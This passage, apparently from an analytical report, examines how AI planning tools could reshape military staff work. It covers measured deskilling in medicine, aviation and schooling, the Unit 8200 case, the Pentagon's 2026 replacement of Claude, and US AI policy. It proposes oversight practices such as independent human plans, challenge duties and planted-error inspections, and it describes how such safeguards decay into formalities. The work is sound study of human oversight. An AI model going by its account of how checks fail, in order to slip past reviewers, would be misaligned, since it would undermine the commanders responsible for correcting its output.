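Suppose a staff has seven functions, as the Networked Staff does, and each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action on a given day. With one expert per function, the chance that at least one function has no expert available is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. With two experts per function it is about 7 per cent, and with three it is below 1 per cent. To reach 7 per cent with only one expert per function, the staff would have to become hard enough to find that each officer's risk fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

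These figures assume that officers are lost independently, which is roughly true of illness and exhaustion but not of missile strikes. A missile that hits a tent with two engineers inside is likely to kill both. Putting them in separate posts is better protection against missiles, but it requires just as many engineers as before. The survival argument therefore supports dispersing a staff more strongly than cutting it. Military Strategy Magazine likewise treats distributing command posts as a tactical need, separate from reorganising for faster decisions.

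AI could partly make up for the lack of backup staff. If the only logistics officer is wounded, a model with current supply data could probably help an artillery officer produce a usable fuel plan. This works only while the staff can reach the model, and an enemy able to find the headquarters would probably also be jamming its communications links.

Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise that people would matter more in a small staff. They expect an enemy to try to assassinate or blackmail the Relational Staff's switchers, because there would be so few of them. Their designs also require officers who can audit a model's recommendations and take over when the network fails. Such officers need years of practice, and the designs would remove many of the posts where they now get it.

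### How officers learn judgement

A captain who keeps an engineer section's running estimate spends much of her time on dull work, such as collecting reports, phoning someone when two of them disagree and changing a number. Sometimes she tells the commander that a bridge will be ready on Thursday and it isn't. After enough of these mistakes, she knows which units' reports are optimistic and which assumptions tend to fail. Ten years later, as a chief of staff, she can use that knowledge to question somebody else's estimate and find its weaknesses.

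If software compiles the estimate, the captain can still read and approve it, but she will make fewer predictions of her own and learn less from being wrong. Jensen and Strohmeyer mention the saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and accept that agents put the value of planning at risk.

Cutting staff posts also shrinks the pool from which an army chooses its senior planners. Suppose four captains now do staff work for every one who becomes a senior planner, so the army can promote the best quarter. If AI lets it abolish three of the four posts, it must either promote everyone who is left or choose people who have never done the work. Richards and Arrington want more expertise per officer, but their design may leave fewer posts in which officers can acquire it.

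A trial in one headquarters would probably not reveal this loss, because the officers taking part would have learned to plan before the software arrived. A small staff with AI could do very well in the trial. The shortage of planning skills would appear perhaps ten years later, when captains who had trained with the software reached senior posts.

Some of the lost practice, however, such as formatting slides, does little to teach judgement. Jensen expects officers to spend the time they save on "what if" questions, and Bell's brigade in the 101st Airborne used the time it saved for more wargaming. A captain could also rehearse 20 river crossings against an AI opponent in a week, far more than she would see in a normal career. Whether she learns more overall depends on whether her headquarters gives her time for this or asks for more plans instead.

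### Measured losses in medicine, flying and school

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether military planners lose skill after using AI. The best evidence from working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors used it for some examinations but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.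 Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

That is a drop of six percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 10.5. Lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, and the number of examinations nearly doubled after the system arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to look. They may instead have stopped concentrating when no box appeared on the screen, which could be easier to reverse.

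Pilots offer a closer comparison with planning. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who had stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew tended to keep these skills better. Most of a staff officer's work is also mental, so planners who only approve drafts may lose their skills in a similar way.

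Junior officers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics, some of them with help from GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without one, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers removed most of the harm.

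None of these results gives a number that applies to a headquarters. An adenoma is either present or absent, and a mathematics exam has an answer key, but trainers can disagree for days about whether a division had a good plan. The army also had a skills problem long before language models, as its own planning handbook reported. The studies still make it plausible that people who use a tool can perform worse when they later work without it, that experience doesn't fully protect them, and that the tool's design matters a great deal.

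### Unit 8200

Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts and decodes communications, is the best-known case of an intelligence organisation that reportedly rebuilt itself around automated analysis. The failure to foresee Hamas's attack from Gaza on 7 October 2023 threw Israeli military intelligence into crisis. AFP's *Israel intelligence unit chief quits over October 7 failure* (2024) reported that the unit's commander, Brigadier General Yossi Sariel, resigned in September 2024.

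Three months later, a Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, described a decade of work to put AI at the centre of Israeli military intelligence. It also reported that the most senior officers had argued fiercely, starting years before the attack, about the quality of the intelligence that AI gathered. According to three sources in the Post's account, summarised in Misbar's *Investigation uncovers decade-long use of Israel’s secretive AI system in Gaza attacks* (2025), the unit under Sariel and other commanders cut Arabic-language specialists, removed leaders who resisted AI and disbanded groups that did not work on data mining. One source said that by the time of the attack, 60 per cent of the unit's people worked in engineering and technology, double the share ten years earlier.

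Two former senior commanders told the Post that the focus on AI had contributed significantly to the failure. One called the unit "an AI factory". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF increases use of AI for Hamas target acquisition as war continues* reports the loss of a "culture of warning" in which even low-ranking analysts could easily take concerns to top commanders. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* also raises concerns about weakened human intelligence.

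There is much better evidence that the reorganisation happened than that it caused the failure. Unit 8200 did produce a warning, a report on Hamas's raid training that an article on the security-law site Lawfare calls a fine example of tactical warning. The article predicts that investigators will find the larger gaps in analysis and structure. The critics could still be right, since such gaps would fit a former unit official's suggestion that the unit had strayed from analysis and put technology first.

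There are also other explanations, including the three in the title of Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024). The Israeli army's own inquiry found that officials explained away five warning signs on the night before the attack, according to a report on Ynet's *Unit 8200* page. More Arabic specialists might not have changed those officials' minds, but an analyst with easy access to a general might have.

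Most of the critics spoke after a disaster, and some had lost the earlier argument. Nobody has published a measure of how well the unit's analysts worked before and after the changes. The technology was mainly data mining and older machine learning, and the unit was gathering intelligence rather than drafting campaign plans.

Even so, the case is relevant to reversibility. The reported changes were deliberate, so they don't show that an organisation drifts without anyone deciding. But they affected who worked there, and an experienced Arabic analyst who has left is harder to bring back than discarded software. The army's later response also included more AI. According to The Yeshiva World's *IDF Launching New AI Division*, officers said that existing systems had failed to combine intelligence, sensor data and human reports into a clear picture, and set up a reserve unit of civilian technology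 experts. This could be lock-in, where an organisation responds to a failure of technology by adding more technology. The officers' diagnosis could equally be correct, because the pieces of the warning did exist and nobody put them together.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a rare test of how hard it is to remove a model that people are using. In early March 2026, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to phase out Claude. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful purposes" and objected to a vendor inserting itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the exceptions the company wanted, on surveillance and autonomous weapons, did not concern operational decisions.

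The tools that users had built around Claude were harder to replace than the model itself. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that it was "simple to swap out the models". But *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, describes prompts and workflows in Maven that developers had made with Anthropic's coding tool, which meant Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers also stood to lose agents they had created to sift large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

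The Pentagon was quicker than that. In mid-March, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, as saying that about 90 per cent of the work had moved by 10 September, and that everything in Maven had moved "months ago". In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using the company's tools. The change took about seven months, one more than planned, and part of it happened during a war.

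The courts did not interrupt it. The federal judge's ruling in August covered only one of the two designations the Pentagon had relied on. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

The public accounts do not say how much money or how many working hours the change took in total. The speed may also have come partly from lighter checks. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon had a board with power to waive many testing and contracting requirements. They also report that when the Pentagon raised the number of cleared suppliers from one to eight on 1 May, it did not add matching staff or facilities to evaluate their models. There is no public evidence that the board waived any requirements in this case.

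It is also unclear whether the work got better or worse. In March, one contractor called Claude the best model and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. The models had changed by then, and neither man cited a test of the plans or summaries they produced.

Lauren Kahn, who led the West Point experiment, said that replacing Claude with another model could increase automation bias for a while. People who have used a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong, and after the change they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the replacement makes different ones. If so, a force that changes models often would never benefit fully from its officers' experience, although it would also be less likely to adopt one model's habits as its own.

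### One supplier, AI in general, or a new kind of staff

Michael sensibly concluded from the dispute that relying on a single model was a mistake. He said it would have been one even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon is less exposed to one company's prices, terms or failures, but a force can still depend on AI itself, whichever company supplies it.

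| What the force depends on | What going back would require | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| One model supplier | Another model, new certification, rebuilt prompts and agents | The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months |
| AI for staff work | Officers who can still do the work without it, and enough time | Some Pentagon staff returned to Excel in March 2026 |
| A staff designed around AI | New posts, recruits, instructors and years of practice | No full case; Unit 8200 is a partial and disputed one |

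Replacing Claude tested only the first of these. It didn't test dependence on Palantir, because Palantir's Maven stayed in place while the models inside it changed. Maven has also replaced several older systems, so a headquarters that wanted to leave it might find that its previous software no longer exists.

The return to Excel is mildly encouraging about AI in general, because staff could do it, although it was slow and they resented it. Claude had been on classified networks only since late 2024, so most of them would have remembered the old way. That advantage fades as people leave. If a fifth of the officers who can plan without AI leave each year and nobody new learns how, 80 per cent of them remain after one year, about 33 per cent after five and about 11 per cent after ten. By then, switching off the software would mean retraining almost the whole staff.

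Orders can speed this up. One official told Vincent of an "edict" that nobody could bring a product into the office without running it through AI at least once, partly to force people to learn. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do work that took four hours on government systems, which suggests why such a rule appeals. But the rule gives the newest staff no reason to find out whether they could have done the work without AI.

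Having more suppliers may encourage the deepest kind of dependence. When the Pentagon had only one model, a commander had an obvious reason to keep enough officers to work without it. With eight available, abolishing those posts looks much safer because another model can take over. Having several models protects the headquarters if a company withdraws or falls behind, but it doesn't help when the network is down, or when all the models make the same mistake and no officer has the experience to notice.

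Armed forces sometimes recover an abandoned skill. The US Naval Academy dropped its requirement for celestial navigation in the late 1990s, once satellites could fix a ship's position, and brought some of the teaching back in 2015 because of worries about cyberattacks. Celestial navigation is covered in textbooks, and an instructor can check a midshipman's answer against the ship's true position. A good planner's judgement would be harder to recover, because much of it has never been written down and the people best able to teach it are the officers a smaller staff would no longer employ.

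## Rules and practices that could keep planning under human judgement

An armed force can protect its planners' judgement through top-down rules or through habits inside each headquarters. The main American rules of 2026 are mostly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. They allow most of the habits that might help, but make at least one harder to fund.

### What the strategy and the memorandum require

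The Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force in its AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Four of the memorandum's instructions matter for planning.

- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. This is also a primary criterion for buying models.
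- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- The AI office must measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. These figures will be the main basis for future funding.
- The department's cost analysts will review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities".

Hegseth also told the department to imagine how it would have designed its processes if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to reinvent them. Some reshaping would therefore follow from an order. But the order requires only that processes change, so whoever redesigns a division's comparison table still decides whether danger to the bridge stays in it.

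The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, also covers the intelligence agencies. It calls for rapid adoption of AI from several suppliers and for "assurance", meaning that the AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It contains no 30-day rule for new models.

Several offices share responsibility for assurance. Under the memorandum, the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods. Congress had already set up a separate process in its annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must produce an assessment framework by June 2027 and assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A supplier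 that releases a model every four months would release six between Hegseth's strategy and the January 2028 deadline.

The same officer therefore has to get new models into use within a month and lead the team that assesses them. The act counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so a specialised tool for a few plans cells could go unassessed.

### Speed and its critics

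Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling obstacles to testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

He has a good case where models are concerned, because slow approval can itself make plans less safe. GPT-4o gave the War College team a plan that ignored resource limits. A headquarters that had spent 18 months approving GPT-4o would have ended up with a much worse tool than any civilian or enemy could use by then.

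Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts. A language model does many tasks and changes often, so a single test before purchase is not enough. They add that rushed evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators who don't know where a model fails learn to distrust it and work around it. The error rates they cite come from a benchmark published in spring 2025 and are a poor guide to current models, but the argument holds as long as each new release fails in different places from the last.

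They wrongly attribute the one-month deadline to the presidential memorandum, when it appears only in the January strategy. They also write that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance. The memorandum does assign the writing of test methods, but it provides no money and doesn't make anyone responsible for testing a model before a particular headquarters plans with it. Their main criticism is therefore still correct.

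Neither side distinguishes between changing a model and changing a procedure. The Pentagon can replace a bad model, as it replaced Claude, more easily than a headquarters can restore its old planning steps. The case for a 30-day rule is therefore weaker for procedures than for software.

### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such judgment does not require manual control. Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person may assess the situation and release a weapon that then acts by itself.

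The directive's definitions do not count planning software as a weapon, because the software only makes recommendations, such as which crossing to use, and a commander makes the decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call the presumption behind this exclusion flawed, because the software has already narrowed the choice by the time the commander sees it. They want the directive to require a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the targets, along with legal reviews, logs and readable records of the model's reasoning.

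The presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No public report seems to show that the Pentagon issued one, though it may have done so without an announcement. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which would still leave out most campaign planning.

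Congress may go further. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" operational decisions about the use of force. That could include a ranked list of river crossings, but whether it includes a running estimate is open to dispute. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version would require records of how systems select targets, a repository of failures and near misses, and a study of how AI affects soldiers' skills. Both versions were committee drafts in the summer, and Liang thought the Senate version's prospects were uncertain.

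A statute would make a practical difference because the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive a test required only by a directive, but not one required by Congress.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers planning software and other decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under it, governments should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects compliance. Training also does little to help officers whose procedures no longer give them time to check a system's output.

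### Framing the problem and planning without AI

Headquarters can start without any of these rules by having staff write down what they think the problem is before anyone opens the software. For the river crossing, staff might list in half a page what could make it fail, including danger to the bridge, the untested southern bank and the enemy commander's nerve. If the finished plan leaves one of these out, somebody can ask why. This practice answers the first premise of the argument for reshaping, that routines favour what they can represent.

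Canter recommends this order of work, and the Norwegian student teams that explored the problem for longer reached different conclusions. The medical evidence supports it less, because AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. But a military staff has to work out which question to ask, while a doctor starts with a fairly clear question about what is wrong with the patient.

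Framing the problem first takes perhaps an hour, and it can build the staff's own blind spots into the plan, as happened when the War College students left out Taiwan. After finishing the half page, the staff should therefore also ask the model what the half page omits.

A more demanding practice is to have a few officers develop a complete course of action without AI and without seeing the software's version. The commander can then compare the two, which weakens the authority that machine output has under the third premise. The practice also bears on the fifth premise, since independent plans stopped one type of plan from taking over the archive in the earlier example. Nobody seems to have tested this practice on a real staff.

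Writing an independent plan without AI for every operation would use up much of the time that AI saves, since Harrell estimates that a plans cell needs about two days for the full process. A cell that writes 20 plans a year could do this for four of them, which would take eight days. It should choose the four at random, because a busy staff would otherwise pick the easy ones. Trainers could then judge each pair without knowing which plan came from the software. If they consistently rated the independent plans lower, the force would have good evidence for relying more on AI.

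### Challenges and second models

A standing duty to challenge recommendations would address the fourth premise, that people and procedures don't reliably correct the machine. Unlike permission to challenge, a duty requires an officer to test the recommendation and record what she found, even if nobody doubts it. In the War College game, an officer with this duty would have had to check the plan against the available resources before play began.

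Assigning someone to disagree may not be enough. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with people who really held the minority view, and found that the real dissenters stimulated more original thinking.

Challenging the software can also make decisions worse. The West Point cadets rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and an officer objects to 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 20 per cent of the right ones. She makes seven justified objections and 18 unjustified ones. If a better model gets 98 right and she objects at the same rates, she makes one or two justified objections and about 20 unjustified ones. She will soon learn that challenging the model is usually a waste of time, although its rare errors may be as dangerous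 as before.

A challenge should therefore lead to a check rather than automatically overturn the recommendation. Staffs could also limit the duty to recommendations that, if wrong, would lead to deaths or be hard to reverse.

Another response to the third premise is to ask several different models, which is fairly easy now that eight suppliers are on the Pentagon's classified networks. But Jensen and colleagues found that models from different companies give much the same advice on some questions, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The staff should put the question to each model separately and look most closely at any answer that differs, because a majority vote would discard it.

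The costs are extra testing and less familiarity, because an officer who uses four models in turn may not know any of them well.

### Switching the system off

Exercises in which the staff works without its software for a day address the fifth premise, that the changes are hard to reverse. They are also the most direct test of whether the organisation has reshaped its planning around the software.

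The best evidence for holding planning days without software comes from aviation, where pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew tended to keep their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A day without software will show whether military captains can compile an estimate themselves, but it can't replace the years of practice that would have taught them how.

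Hegseth's strategy discourages exercises without AI, because they risk a review of their funding. A five-day exercise that uses AI for four days and loses it on the fifth would presumably avoid that review, and commanders could also defend it as preparation for enemy jamming. They should keep the day of the cutoff secret, because staff who know it can print out the software's tables the night before.

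### Records and local tests

A mark like the asterisk Pool and colleagues proposed for hamlet scores could show which parts of a plan came from a machine. In the earlier example of 30 exercise reports, a doctrine writer would then know that the 24 brigades with the same idea about reserves had all used the same model. This would slow the loop in the fifth premise.

Nobody has published a trial of authorship records in planning, and authorship is often mixed, since an officer might keep a model's idea but rewrite every word. It would be more useful to record decisions, including which options and criteria the software proposed, which ones the officers rejected, and why.

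The software can keep most of this log by itself, so the log mainly requires secure storage and the minutes officers spend writing their reasons. An investigator couldn't tell from the log alone whether an assumption mattered, and would need to rerun the prompt on the same model. That model may have been replaced by then under the 30-day rule, so the department would have to keep old versions available.

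The second premise is that forces adopt routines for reasons other than proven effectiveness. Staffs can counter this by testing models on their own tasks, as soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps did when they switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. For planning, a division could collect 30 old orders with known problems, such as a bridge too weak for tanks or two units on the same road, and test every new model on them.

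If a model misses the trap in three of the 30 orders, its estimated error rate on such orders is about 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 27 per cent. Even a model with a perfect score could have an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. A test of this size would expose a bad model but would rarely distinguish between two good ones. It also measures only the mistakes its designers thought of.

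Experienced planners might need several weeks to write the problems, and would have to keep them secret so that suppliers could not train models on them. After that, a staff could run the test on a new model overnight and spend a few days marking the answers. Serious testing could therefore fit within the 30-day rule if headquarters prepare the tests before the model arrives.

### Who answers for a procedure

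These practices assume that somebody is responsible for maintaining them. Suppose a headquarters deletes the step in which an officer checks the software's estimate of the enemy battalion's movements, and the battalion then destroys the bridge. The developer supplied the product the Pentagon ordered, the intelligence officer followed the procedure, and the commander signed a plan that had passed every remaining check. This is institutional automation bias in its strong sense, where the procedure itself accepts the software's output without a human check.

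*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides the people around a military AI system into developers, users and integrators. The integrators, whom such accounts leave out, connect the other two groups and fit the system into an existing organisation. To do this well, they need to understand both the technology and the norms of the people who will use it. The article is about decisions to go to war, but planning staffs also have integrators, including the engineers who sat beside soldiers in the XVIII Airborne Corps and the experts whom the GenAI.mil task force places in units.

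In the example, an integrator may have been the only person who knew both that the model's estimates were unreliable when the enemy was hiding and that the new procedure no longer included a check. That knowledge is a good reason to hold integrators accountable for the design of the procedure, but not for the plan, because they have no authority to accept a risk to soldiers' lives, especially if they work for a contractor.

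American rules only partly cover this case. The presidential memorandum makes commanders accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but the provision does not mention the quality of plans. The House draft would require procedures to identify the commanders and operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. Neither text provides for identifying who removed a step from the planning process months earlier.

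Hegseth's strategy creates a post that could fill the gap. It required each service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI Integration Lead, who is responsible for developing AI capabilities together with ways of fighting. These leads could sign every change that removes or automates a planning step, giving a reason and a review date. The commander would still answer for the plan, the integrator for advice about the system's limits, and the lead for the decision to change the procedure.

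This arrangement would slow planning somewhat, and commanders might use the lead as a scapegoat. Officers also change posts every few years, so the signature has to bind the office as well as the person. Whoever takes over as lead should have to renew the change or reverse it.

### When a safeguard becomes a formality

Congress has also ordered a committee of senior Pentagon officials to prepare for much more advanced AI. The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months and report by 31 January 2027, but gives it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that busy members will send subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies Congress and leaves the difficult disagreements for later. By the end of June, three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public material showed whether the committee existed, though the law doesn't require an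 announcement.

The same can happen in a headquarters. A tired officer types "no concerns" in the box for challenges. Planners who are supposed to work independently look at the software's plan because they are short of time. Instead of writing the half page on the problem, someone copies a paragraph from the last operation. All the required documents are there, and they may reassure the commander more than a missing document would.

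An inspector who only reads the documents will miss whether reviewers are checking the drafts. One better method is to plant errors. Many airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans and record whether the screener notices. In an exercise, an inspector could put ten mistakes into draft plans. A reviewer who checks every draft and notices 70 per cent of errors would on average find seven, whereas one who notices errors at the same rate but checks only 30 per cent of drafts would find about two. If the inspector set the pass mark at five, each reviewer would get the wrong verdict about one time in 20. The inspector would have to remove the mistakes afterwards and should never plant them in a live plan.

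Existing logs also record the time between opening a recommendation and approving it, which shows whether anyone could have read it. File histories show whether the independent plan came first. An inspector can also ask when a safeguard last delayed or changed a plan. If nobody can remember an occasion after a year of use, either the software is excellent or the safeguard has stopped working, and planted errors can help to show which. Commanders should not set a target for the number of challenges, because staffs could meet it with trivial objections.

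The inspector also has to be independent. The Army trainers who watch division exercises are well placed to inspect, because they don't work for the commander of the staff they watch and already record which planning steps it skips. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for realistic testing of autonomous weapons and related AI, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
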